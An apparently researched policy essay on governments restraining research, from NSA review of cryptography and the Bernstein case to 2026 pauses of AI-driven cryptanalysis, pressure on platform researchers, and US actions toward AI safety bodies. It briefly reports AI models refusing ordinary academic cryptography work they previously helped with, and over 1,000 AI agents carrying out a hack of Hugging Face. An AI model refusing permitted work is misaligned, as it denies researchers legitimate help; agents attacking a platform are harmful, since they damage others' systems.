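The National Science Foundation paid for much of the academic work on cryptography. In 1977 NSA officials told the foundation that the law gave their agency control over such grants. The foundation's lawyers found no such law, but the foundation agreed to let the NSA comment on proposals.

In August 1980 Adleman learned that the NSA wanted to pay for part of a project he had submitted to the National Science Foundation. He refused because he feared that the agency could classify work it paid for. After newspapers took up the case, the foundation itself paid for his research. The dispute was over who would have the right to keep the results secret.

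Inman had meanwhile asked to talk with the universities. The American Council on Education set up a Public Cryptography Study Group. Its members included the NSA's general counsel and people from the main mathematical and computing societies, among them Hellman and Davida. In February 1981 the group recommended a trial of voluntary prepublication review. Authors would send the agency a manuscript at about the time they sent it to a journal, and the agency would request any changes it wanted and explain them as far as secrecy allowed. A committee of five, most of them chosen by the president's science adviser, would advise on disagreements. Authors could ignore the procedure without penalty.

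Davida alone dissented. In *The Case Against Restraints on Nongovernmental Research in Cryptography* (1981), he called the agency's efforts "unnecessary, divisive, wasteful, and chilling" and told it to stay ahead of its rivals by doing better research. He argued that the country needed open cryptography to protect the private records accumulating in computers. He also thought nobody could define the field's boundaries, because its results come from number theory and other ordinary mathematics. His colleagues' best argument was that a voluntary scheme might prevent a compulsory one. Congress did not pass one, though it had shown little interest in doing so before.

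There is no reliable public count of how many papers authors submitted or how many the agency changed. Reviewers and authors corresponded privately, and many cryptographers never took part. The best-known failure came in 1989, when Merkle, by then at Xerox, wrote a paper on fast ciphers. The NSA asked Xerox not to publish it, and the company complied. The review was voluntary, but Merkle had little real choice because his employer made the decision. A copy reached the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet, and nobody prosecuted him.

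Open research still flourished. An annual conference on cryptology began in Santa Barbara in 1981, and foreigners attended freely. If the review suppressed important ideas, other researchers probably rediscovered them within a few years, although nobody can check this for papers that authors quietly dropped.

### Born secret and the hydrogen bomb article

Inman had wanted more than a voluntary scheme. According to James Bamford's *The Puzzle Palace* (1982), he hoped for the kind of authority over cryptology that the Department of Energy had over nuclear weapons.

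That authority rested on the "born secret" doctrine. The Atomic Energy Act defines all data on the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons as restricted, except what the government has released. On this reading, even a person without a clearance who works out a weapon principle from library books may not publish it.

In early 1979 the government tested the doctrine on *The Progressive*, a small magazine in Wisconsin. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had written an article explaining the principle of the hydrogen bomb, using published sources, interviews and authorised visits to weapons factories. He wanted to show that secrecy mainly kept citizens out of the debate about nuclear weapons. An editor sent the draft to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy, and the government sued to stop publication.

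Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March. He accepted that the article was not a manual for building a hydrogen bomb but thought it might help a medium-sized country get one sooner. He wrote that a mistaken ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". The physicist Hans Bethe, who had defended Oppenheimer in 1954, supported the government with a sworn statement. Other weapons physicists supported the magazine and said the main ideas were already public. Morland and the magazine's editor turned down security clearances, so they could not read some of the evidence in their own case.

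The information did not stay secret through the summer. A researcher working for the magazine's side found reports with similar information on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, where officials had put them by mistake. Then Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer interested in weapons, wrote his own account of the secret in a letter to a senator, and a Madison newspaper printed it on 16 September. The government dropped the case the next day.

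The appeals court had heard arguments only days before, and it dismissed the case as moot because nothing was left to decide. One trial judge's preliminary injunction does not bind other courts, so the constitutional question remains open. The magazine published the article in its November issue. The government had delayed it by about six months but, by suing, had also revealed to readers that Morland was broadly right. No hydrogen bomb is known to have drawn on the article, although a weapons programme that used it would not have said so.

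### Source code as speech

Congress never gave the NSA a law making cryptography "born secret", or classified from the moment of its creation. After 1981 the agency exerted influence mainly through export licences, on which it advised the State Department. In the early 1990s American companies could usually export encryption software only if its keys were too short to resist a determined attacker. Many companies sold the weak version at home too because they did not want to maintain two.

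In 1993, the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt communications while government agencies kept the keys needed to read them (Castro, *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, 2026). The computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious vulnerability in it, and the administration eventually abandoned the chip.

Daniel Bernstein was a doctoral student at Berkeley when he wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. He wanted to publish its source code and a paper about it, but the State Department told him he needed an arms exporter's licence. He sued in 1995 with help from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group.

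The government argued that source code was a device, because a computer could run it. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in April 1996 that it was speech, because programmers read it and use it to explain ideas to one another. In December she held that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, because officials had no firm deadline or clear standard for decisions, and applicants could not challenge a refusal in court. The administration moved most encryption from the State Department's export control list to the Commerce Department's, and in 1997 she ruled against those regulations too. An appeals court upheld her decision by two votes to one in May 1999.

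But that appeals ruling has no force as precedent. The court withdrew it in September 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government then changed the rules and the rehearing never took place. From January 2000, companies could sell most encryption products abroad after a technical review, and programmers could post source code online if they notified the government. In April 2000, a different appeals court agreed in *Junger v. Daley* that the Constitution protects source code, but it left room for national security limits. A judge dismissed what remained of Bernstein's lawsuit in 2003.

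The lawsuit probably sped up the change without causing it. Cryptographers had found allies in companies that wanted to sell their work and were losing foreign sales to competitors. Members of Congress from both parties had sponsored bills to relax the controls, and anyone abroad could already download strong encryption.

### The pauses of 2026

That industry had less reason to resist in 2026. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the government and the leading AI companies began talks that summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that their models were advancing much faster than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies believed they could plausibly break encryption with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China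 would steal the work, and the administration asked for a pause.

On 2 December the NSA urged the operators of national security systems to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies said that the flaws posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the official post-quantum standards. They had reported the flaws to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected algorithms, describe their methods or say when they had found the flaws, and they promised further safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

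Reuters reported the proposed restrictions on 6 December, citing two anonymous sources. The report, carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), lists three possible rules. People in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work. Commercial users of AI would face limits on looking for weaknesses in encryption algorithms. The NSA would also be the first to see any significant code-breaking result. The agency had shown its proposals to the companies, but Reuters could not find out whether the NSA meant them as formal requirements, how widely they would apply or who would enforce them.

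The same sources said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused such research at the NSA's request. One said Anthropic had stopped in October, and both said Google's work had nearly stopped in November. VandeHei was less sure that all the companies had complied. The NSA did not answer Reuters' questions, but by 8 December it was disputing the reports, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

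Even so, officials probably asked for some kind of pause. Several news organisations reported the request separately, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government had "correctly" decided that such decisions were its to make. The exact terms are much less certain. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat* (2026) calls the proposals a directive, which is more than Reuters established, and adds that the agency's legal authority is unclear.

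### Whether the research should stop

Most of the cryptographers and security experts who replied opposed the restrictions. Shafi Goldwasser of MIT, who won computer science's Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, supports careful disclosure when a discovery threatens systems in use, and welcomes closer work with the security agencies (Goldwasser 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). But she objects to slowing the discoveries themselves, because people trust a cipher only after experts have tried for years to break it. She has a commercial interest, having co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her view has been the usual one in her field for decades. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her in their joint statement, which was about as close as they came to publicly disagreeing with the government.

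Paul Grubbs, an academic cryptographer at the University of Michigan, was much angrier. In *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, Grubbs (2026) accepts that the safety concerns are legitimate but thinks the restrictions could let the NSA strangle independent research, as it has tried to do at various points over half a century. Colleagues had told him that AI models were refusing ordinary academic work they would have helped with a few weeks earlier. Anthropic announced sweeping new limits on cryptographic uses of its models while he was writing.

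Industry figures mostly opposed controls on national security grounds. Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, reports that prominent companies and independent experts said controls would damage national security. Castro, writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that supports the technology industry, argues that Americans would be more exposed if researchers could not look for flaws. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and that foreign companies would do the work instead.

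The time gained by a pause depends on how far Chinese models lag behind American ones. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates as low as 90 days, and Anthropic had already paused for nearly two months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, expects freely downloadable Chinese models to take closer to 12 months to make the same discoveries. He still sees a serious drawback to the pause. The companies' models will be able to break more ciphers as they improve in general, whether or not anyone is checking, and defenders will not know which ciphers to replace first.

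Mowshowitz nevertheless supports letting the government decide, because he thinks it is best equipped to do so. Some people who work on AI safety went further. He quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of more powerful AI. Soares remarked with evident satisfaction that it turns out "we can regulate math". Others he quotes would like to require clearances for all research that makes AI more capable. Advocates of a pause have some reason to welcome the precedent, since it shows that the leading companies can stop a line of research when officials ask. But an agency that can demand a clearance for research on dangerous capabilities could also demand one from outsiders who test for those capabilities.

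### 1977 and 2026 compared

In 1977 the NSA had most of the expertise, but the academic field was hard to close because a graduate student could do original work with a pencil and a library. By 2026 much of the new ability was in a few companies' models, and the agency learned of the discoveries because the companies told it. The agency can therefore reach most of the American work through three firms. Cryptographers without access to the best models can still work by hand or use open models, but they will be slower than the people they are trying to check. Foreign staff are in a worse position. One of Reuters' sources said some non-American cryptographers could lose access to their own work if it were classified.

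The word "voluntary" also means something different now. Under the 1981 arrangement, an author who disagreed with a reviewer could publish anyway. A request to a company binds its researchers once the managers agree, much as happened to Merkle at Xerox, and a professor whose chatbot refuses to help has not agreed to anything. The companies themselves are not entirely free to refuse. In June 2026 Anthropic took two models offline to comply with an export-control directive (Ortutay, 2026, *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions*). Nobody has shown that officials threatened anything similar over cryptography, but the companies would know it was possible.

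Judges could intervene in the earlier disputes because the government had given somebody an order. It had told Bernstein to get a licence, and *The Progressive* faced an injunction. When a company accepts a private request, there is no obvious order to challenge, and the First Amendment restrains the government, not Anthropic. Users could argue that officials had coerced the company into silencing them, which the Supreme Court held unlawful in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), but they would need evidence of the threat. A formal rule would be easier to challenge. If the Commerce Department required mathematicians to get a licence or clearance before publishing, they could use most of Bernstein's arguments. A limit on what a commercial model will do for its users is a harder case, because Bernstein wanted to publish a program, while these users want to use someone else's.

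The government has a better argument for restricting disclosure than it had in 1977. Diffie, Hellman and their colleagues were mostly publishing ways to protect messages, and the NSA feared losing foreign intelligence. The companies' unpublished findings concern flaws in systems that people still depend on and that will take years to replace. Publishing the methods now could help criminals and foreign spies before the repairs are finished. A temporary ban on releasing a working attack would be reasonable, and it would apply equally to all researchers, whatever they think of the NSA. Clearances are different, because officials choose who gets them and what their holders may say.

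Of the proposals, the first look most needs an outside check. The NSA protects American communications, but it also reads foreign ones, so it can gain from a flaw that nobody repairs. Castro recalls that documents leaked in 2013 exposed the agency's secret efforts to weaken encryption, including its influence on an official standard that the government later withdrew. The agency acted better in December 2026, when it warned the public sooner than the companies had expected. If somebody outside the agency enforced a deadline for telling the people who maintain the affected systems, prompt warnings would depend less on the agency's goodwill.

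## Researchers of online platforms in the United States, 2023 to 2026

People who study online platforms need data that belongs to the companies they study, whereas a cryptographer can do original mathematics without official help. In the United States, most of them work at small university centres and nonprofits that depend on grants. Of all the experts who have clashed with a government, they are probably in the position most similar to that of AI safety researchers. From 2023, members of Congress, private litigants and then the second Trump administration accused the platform researchers of helping officials to censor Americans.

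### What the researchers did

The best-known centre was the Stanford Internet Observatory, which Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, founded in 2019. Its staff traced covert influence campaigns, including one they exposed in 2022 that used fake accounts to promote American interests abroad. Meta later linked that campaign to people associated with the US military. The staff also looked for child abuse material. In 2023 they found more than 3,000 suspected instances of it in LAION-5B, a public dataset that developers used to train AI image generators, and documented networks of Instagram accounts selling sexual images made by minors.

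They got into trouble for their work on false claims about elections and vaccines. In 2020 the Observatory, the University of Washington and two other organisations formed the Election Integrity Partnership. Its analysts, many of them students, collected reports of misleading posts about voting, some of them from state and local election officials. They published their findings and, when a post seemed to break a platform's rules, sent the platform a link and left it to decide what to do. According to the partnership's final report, *The Long Fuse* (2021), platforms acted on 35 percent of these links, mostly by adding a label, and removed 13 percent of all the links sent. A similar group, the Virality Project, tracked claims about Covid vaccines in 2021.

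### The charge of censorship by proxy

The First Amendment stops the government from suppressing lawful speech, but a private company may remove it. Critics said officials had used the researchers to get around this limit. If an official asks a university to ask a platform to take down a post, its author may never learn that the government was involved.

The critics had some evidence. The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, helped connect the partnership with election officials, and some of the Stanford students had interned at the agency. Stamos had said the partnership filled a gap because the government lacked the money and legal authority to do the work itself. The Virality Project told Twitter that the posts it tracked included "true content which might promote vaccine hesitancy", such as accounts of real side effects. The Observatory replied that it had never asked platforms to remove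 posts about side effects. The National Science Foundation had also given Stanford and the University of Washington about $3 million for research on misinformation, so Congress had a legitimate reason to ask questions.

Other parts of the charge were wrong. The partnership sent platforms fewer than 5,000 links. The 22 million tweets it is popularly claimed to have had censored were tweets it counted afterwards for its research. But researchers who send a company individual posts to review are helping to moderate the platform as well as studying it. They could have published the same analysis without sending the links, which would have made it much harder to call them censors.

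### Murthy v. Missouri

Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users sued Biden administration officials in 2022. Two of the users, Jay Bhattacharya and Martin Kulldorff, were epidemiologists who had opposed lockdowns. They alleged officials had got platforms to suppress their views, so the case was partly about whether the government had silenced experts. Bhattacharya later became director of the National Institutes of Health.

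In July 2023 Terry Doughty, a federal judge in Louisiana, barred many officials from pressing platforms to remove lawful posts, and from working with the Observatory and its partnerships for that purpose. An appeals court narrowed the order and dropped the ban on working with the researchers. It still found that the White House, the surgeon general's office, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the FBI had probably coerced or strongly encouraged platforms to take posts down. It later found the same of CISA.

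The Supreme Court overturned the order on 26 June 2024 by six votes to three. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for the majority that none of the plaintiffs had standing, meaning a personal injury that a court could trace to the defendants and remedy. Each plaintiff had to show that a particular official had probably caused a particular platform to restrict the plaintiff's posts, and was likely to do so again. The platforms had their own reasons to moderate, and had restricted some of the plaintiffs before officials contacted the platforms. Much of the official pressure had also eased by the time of the lawsuit.

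The court did not decide whether the officials had broken the law, or how hard an official may push a platform before its decision counts as the government's. The ruling did not clear researchers, though they sometimes cite it as if it had. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the dissenters, thought that one plaintiff, the health activist Jill Hines, did have standing and that the White House had coerced Facebook. Two months later Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote to Congress that senior officials had repeatedly pressured the company over Covid posts, including jokes, and that the pressure was wrong.

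### Subpoenas and the end of the Observatory

The House Judiciary Committee, chaired by the Republican Jim Jordan, could demand records without first persuading a court. In 2023 a subcommittee that Jordan also led subpoenaed the Observatory's records, including its correspondence with officials and platforms, and made similar demands of other universities and nonprofits. That May, Hines and Jim Hoft, the publisher of a right-wing website, sued Stamos, Stanford and others, alleging that they had conspired with the government. Hines and Hoft were also plaintiffs in the case against the Biden administration. Stanford reportedly spent millions of dollars on lawyers.

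Stamos left the Observatory in late 2023. In June 2024 news came out that Stanford had not renewed the contract of its research director, Renée DiResta, that other staff were leaving, and that the Observatory would do no more work on elections. The Supreme Court threw out the order against officials less than two weeks later.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026), issued in a later visa case, attributes the Observatory's end to the congressional inquiry, the document demands and the private lawsuits. Stanford denied that it was closing the Observatory, saying that the founding grants were running out and that the child safety work would continue under new leadership. Both accounts are probably true, since new donors had little reason to pay for a centre that spent so much of its time dealing with lawyers. Such pressure did not always stop research,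 since the University of Washington's centre faced much the same demands and kept studying elections.

### Grants cancelled in 2025

On his first day back in office, President Trump signed an order that called the previous administration's efforts against misinformation a cover for censorship. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation announced that it would no longer support research on combating misinformation if the results could be used to infringe Americans' freedom of speech. The same day, it began cancelling hundreds of grants, many of them on diversity.

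By January 2026 the foundation had reportedly cancelled or suspended 1,996 grants, according to figures cited in *Science under Threat?* (Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer, 2026). That total covers every field, and research on platforms was a small part of it. A government is entitled to choose which subjects it funds, but cancelling a grant halfway through a project is harsher than declining to fund it, because the researcher has already hired students and turned down other work. The foundation's test also held researchers responsible for what others might do with their findings.

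### The visa policy

American immigration law lets the secretary of state exclude or deport a foreigner whose presence could seriously harm foreign policy. The person's opinions or associations are not grounds for this if they would be lawful in the United States, unless the secretary personally decides that a compelling foreign policy interest is at stake and tells Congress.

Secretary of State Marco Rubio used this power for a visa policy he announced on 28 May 2025. It covered foreigners "responsible for, or complicit in" censoring Americans, along with their immediate families. Most of the examples in the internal memo were things only governments do, such as threatening people with arrest for their posts on American platforms. The first targets, in July, were government officials. The State Department accused a Brazilian Supreme Court judge and several colleagues of censorship in their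 handling of the case against former president Jair Bolsonaro.

In December the State Department applied the policy much more widely. A cable told consular officers to search the work histories of applicants for H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners. Officers were to look for work in fact-checking, content moderation, compliance, or "trust and safety" (protecting users from abuse), and to try to refuse the visa if they found any. On 5 December the European Commission fined the platform X about $140 million, partly for denying researchers access to public data, and Rubio called the fine an attack on the American people. On 23 December he barred five Europeans from entering the United States.

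- Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, had warned X's owner, Elon Musk, in 2024 that the platform could face penalties under European law.
- Imran Ahmed runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which publishes research on hate and false claims online and urges advertisers to respond.
- Clare Melford runs the Global Disinformation Index, which rated news sites by their risk of spreading disinformation.
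- Josephine Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg work at HateAid, a German nonprofit that helps victims of online abuse get posts removed.

Ahmed was already living in the United States as a permanent resident. Rubio had declared him deportable four days earlier without telling him. A New York judge temporarily barred the government from detaining him. The department publicly cited a petition asking platforms to give researchers data among its reasons for the five cases.

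### The coalition's suit against Rubio

Ahmed's and Melford's organisations belong to the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which has about 500 members in 47 countries. The coalition sued Rubio and two other cabinet members on 9 March 2026, claiming that the policy punished people for taking one side of a political argument, was too vague to obey, and went beyond what administrative law allows. In its complaint, it argued that the First Amendment forbids only government censorship, so nobody could tell what "censoring Americans" meant for a private person (Coalition for Independent Technology Research, 2026).

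At the hearing on 13 May, the government's lawyer said that a person with no ties to a foreign government who argued for more moderation "has nothing to fear from this policy". The judge, James Boasberg, asked how that fitted the cases of the five people barred in December. The lawyer answered that the government's legal team lacked the full records and that judging the policy by those five cases would be unfair. Law360's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio et al* (2026) reported that month that the government also wanted the suit dismissed, arguing that the coalition had suffered no injury.

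Boasberg suspended the policy on 14 July. Unlike the plaintiffs in *Murthy*, the coalition got past the question of standing, because it could show damage to its own work. Members had taken their names off its report and website, and it had stopped holding events in the United States. The government argued that those members had made their own choices. Boasberg replied that their reaction was predictable, since Rubio had told others in the field to "reverse course" or face the same treatment.

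On the main question, Boasberg found that the policy probably discriminated by viewpoint, because a foreigner who wanted less moderation had no comparable reason to worry. The policy therefore fails the test of whether a limit applies equally to experts who agree with the government. Boasberg accepted that the government may act against foreign officials who use state power to silence Americans, and he said Breton's case was harder to decide than the researchers'. He did not rule on whether the policy was too vague or whether any particular person could be deported. He also refused to order the government in advance not to retaliate against the coalition's members.

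The law firm Fragomen notes that the stay protects everyone in this line of work, not only the coalition's members, but that officials still review most temporary visa applicants' social media. The two sides then argued about how much of the policy the stay covered. On 4 November 2026 the court agreed with the coalition that the stay covered paragraph 8, according to the filings listed in *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* by the Knight First Amendment Institute, which represents the coalition. The stay is provisional, and the court has yet to give a final judgment.

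### How far scientists have censored themselves

The evidence of a chilling effect on platform researchers comes mostly from sworn statements. One member of the coalition skipped its 2025 summit in Berlin because they feared being refused re-entry. Emma Briant, a British academic at Notre Dame, said she censored her own writing and considered the risk of detention when deciding whether to accept speaking invitations, even within the United States. The government dismissed these fears as anxiety. The witnesses had an interest in the outcome, and they cannot show how many colleagues did the same. But they feared a policy that officials had already used against people in their field.

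*Protecting Science from Government Intimidation* (Matias, 2026), an article for the Union of Concerned Scientists, cites a January 2026 survey of American scientists in general, not just those who study online platforms. It found that 47 percent had reframed their work and 36 percent had abandoned plans for at least one project. Matias, who studies online platforms at Cornell, also gave evidence for the coalition.

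The survey came from SciOPS, a standing panel of academic scientists run from Arizona State University. Two SciOPS researchers describe it in *US Researchers Say Trump’s Attack On Science Has Resulted In Self-Censorship*, which Techdirt republished. The survey team drew a random sample from the panel and got answers from 280 scientists at 131 universities, in fields including biology, chemistry, computer science and public health. The team asked whether they had taken any of several self-censoring actions since January 2025 because they worried about harm to their work or career. Besides the figures that Matias cites, 43 percent had warned students or collaborators to be careful what they said in public. SciOPS reports on its own page that 55 percent had edited keywords, and it calls the survey nationally representative.

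With 280 answers, each percentage could be off by about six points through chance. A bigger problem is that scientists upset by the new policies may have been more likely to reply. The question also covered very different behaviour. A biologist who deletes the word "diversity" from a grant proposal and runs the same experiment has lost much less than one who drops the experiment. There is no comparable figure from before 2025, and some scientists have always avoided topics that funders dislike.

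Rohner and colleagues searched 28,081 economics working papers from January 2020 to June 2026 for words that federal agencies had reportedly begun to flag in early 2025, such as "equity" and "climate crisis". They compared universities that get an above-median share of their research money from the federal government with universities that get less. After the list of flagged words came out, the share of papers using one in connection with gender, race or the environment fell by 2.5 percentage points more at the universities with more federal funding. The drop also appeared in papers that acknowledged no federal money, so cancelled grants cannot explain all of it. About half of it came from papers whose main question was about one of those subjects, so economists were not just changing their wording.

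That is far below 36 percent, but Rohner and colleagues measured something narrower. Their method misses any change that affected all American universities equally, as well as projects that economists dropped before writing anything. The result is also fairly fragile. When they sorted authors by their own university and ignored their co-authors, the drop shrank to 1.2 points and was no longer statistically significant. Together, the two studies make it likely that some scientists have changed what they work on, but neither gives a reliable figure for how many. Neither looked at platform researchers separately, and the share who changed their work may well be higher among them.

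### What the companies did themselves

The platforms did some of the damage to this field. The coalition formed in 2022, after Meta demanded that two New York University researchers drop a study of how disinformation spread on its service. In 2023 Twitter, now X, ended free access to its data and began charging up to tens of thousands of dollars a month. In August 2024 Meta shut CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers and journalists used to follow popular posts, and offered a replacement to a narrower group. In *The U.S. is targeting researchers who help us understand the effects*, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, the coalition's director accuses companies of continuing to cut off data and take researchers to court.

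The First Amendment gives researchers no claim against a company that closes its data feed. They need a contract or a law, and Europe has such a law, which is partly why X was fined. But a judge can dismiss a company's lawsuit against researchers. X sued Ahmed's centre in July 2023, claiming its research had driven advertisers away. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in March 2024, writing that X was trying to punish the centre for its speech. Less than two years later, the State Department tried to deport Ahmed over the same kind of work.

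Officials have also investigated a group that a company was suing. In November 2023 X sued Media Matters, a liberal watchdog that had reported on advertisements appearing beside pro-Nazi posts, and the attorney general of Texas opened an investigation of the group the same day. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), whose current inquiry into AI labs also involves METR, demanded Media Matters' records in May 2025. Federal judges blocked the Texas and FTC demands because they were probably retaliation, but by then Media Matters had laid off staff and was also paying lawyers to fight X.

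## What governments have done to AI safety research since 2025

Governments have treated AI safety researchers less harshly than people who study online platforms. No public reports describe a government arresting or deporting anyone for AI safety research. But since 2025 American officials have told their own AI institute to stop publishing reports on models, announced they would demand information from METR, and acted twice against Anthropic, which employs many safety researchers. Some of these actions limited researchers' work, while others hurt only their employer.

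### New names for two institutes

Britain and the United States both announced government institutes for AI safety in November 2023, and both had dropped the word "safety" by mid-2025. Britain did so first, in February 2025, when ministers turned the AI Safety Institute into the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse images. They said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Its staff kept studying whether advanced models might deceive people or escape human control, so most of what people usually call AI safety research survived.

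The American change was more political in tone. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. He wanted its staff to test models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, assess foreign models, and help protect American companies from burdensome foreign rules. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) calls the renaming more than cosmetic.

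The institute's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had already tried to influence the work of outside researchers. According to Wired, in March 2025 NIST sent a revised agreement to the companies, universities and nonprofits in the institute's research consortium. It dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members, and asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". A government may decide what its own staff study, but this agreement covered people who worked elsewhere. The pressure was still mild, since a member who objected could leave the consortium and continue the same research.

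On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", and the American institute changed its name again, from CAISI to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) points out that the order keeps the existing legal definition of AI, so the new term covers the same technology.

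### An institute that publishes less

The American institute went through two directors in the first seven months of 2026. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the White House removed him four days into the job, which people attributed partly to its antipathy towards Anthropic. MeriTalk cites a Washington Post report that officials acted after realizing where he had worked. However, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Burns was still going through the hiring process when the department picked Chris Fall instead.

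Hostility to Anthropic seems a likelier reason for Burns's departure than concern about a conflict of interest, since he had never hidden his career and the administration was by then fighting the company in court. If so, the department lost a qualified director because of a dispute he had no part in. A government can reasonably worry about an official who would be testing a former employer's models. Ian Hogarth dealt with a similar conflict at the British institute by selling his stake in Anthropic.

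Fall held the job for about three months. Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department confirmed his resignation on 20 July. NIST's director became acting head and still held both jobs in November.

The institute also became more secretive. In May the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, part of its website about agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June, officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told the institute to stop publishing its reports, according to a Wall Street Journal article summarized by Gizmodo.

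Republican Senator Ted Budd objected within weeks. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026), dated 26 June, asked the White House to let the institute publish as much of its research as possible. Budd argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the institute's work on security flaws in the Chinese DeepSeek models had helped Americans avoid unsafe products. He also supported a large role for the NSA in testing, so he was not asking for everything to be public. OpenAI, whose models the institute tests, urged policymakers to give the institute more money and support.

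In November ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, exaggerated when it reported that the institute "has stopped publishing its research". NIST lists assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, which their developer released after the reported instruction. The list also includes advice to developers on preparing for incidents during training and testing. Officials may have exempted Chinese models or relaxed the instruction after the complaints.

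An exemption for Chinese models would have a reasonable explanation. Anyone can download the GLM models, so a report on them reveals no company secrets, whereas American companies give the institute confidential access to unreleased models. A report on a model's hacking capabilities might also help criminals, but officials could remove the dangerous details and publish the rest, as the British institute does. If a government publishes the flaws of Chinese models and withholds those of American ones, it gives its citizens a lopsided picture, even if each report is accurate.

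This limited researchers themselves. The institute's staff are public employees with no right to publish official reports on their own authority, but other specialists lost the chance to check and use their results.

The staff may also be losing some independence. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the institute's officials to report informally to one of its offices. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions. Critics fear that officials will alter or tone down findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the institute more attention and perhaps increase its budget, which is about an eighth of the British institute's. Eisenhower's science advisers did gain influence from a similar move, but they had other jobs to go back to, while the institute's employees depend on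 the government for their whole salary.

### METR and the Federal Trade Commission

METR, the nonprofit that tests the labs' models, works outside the government. On 30 September 2026 the FTC, which enforces the law against unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers. A senior official said the agency would also send formal demands to METR, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers*.

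It is not clear when the FTC began its inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic. *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify* (Constantin, 2026) cites a spokesperson as saying that the agency opened it in the summer. A senior official told the New York Post that the agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had started it "a few weeks ago", but also that it predated the hack of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. More than 1,000 of OpenAI's AI agents carried out the hack, which OpenAI disclosed in July. The Milwaukee Sun reported that Ferguson was already concerned about the companies before the hack, and that the hack made the matter more urgent.

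On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which are compulsory requests similar to subpoenas. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered records on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The agency planned to send demands to third-party AI organisations later. *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI promised to "engage constructively".

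The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October, the day the company pitched investors on its stock market listing. A spokesperson said that individuals at other AI companies had received similar demands but gave no details (Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Public reports do not show that METR has received a demand of either kind.

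The request for information was not an accusation against METR, which sells nothing to consumers, though several news reports mistakenly called it an AI lab. OpenAI and Anthropic had used METR for independent investigations of their security incidents, so a regulator looking into those incidents would naturally want to see its files. METR was already sharing what it knew. Its *Updates* show that its president, Chris Painter, submitted written testimony on the Hugging Face attack to the Senate on 30 September, the day the FTC official named the organisation.

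The inquiry could still do harm. Labs show METR confidential material about unreleased models and their internal monitoring, and they may share less if the FTC can obtain it from METR. Lawyers also cost money, though METR can afford them better than most nonprofits. In August it announced about $71 million in funding commitments from the previous six months.

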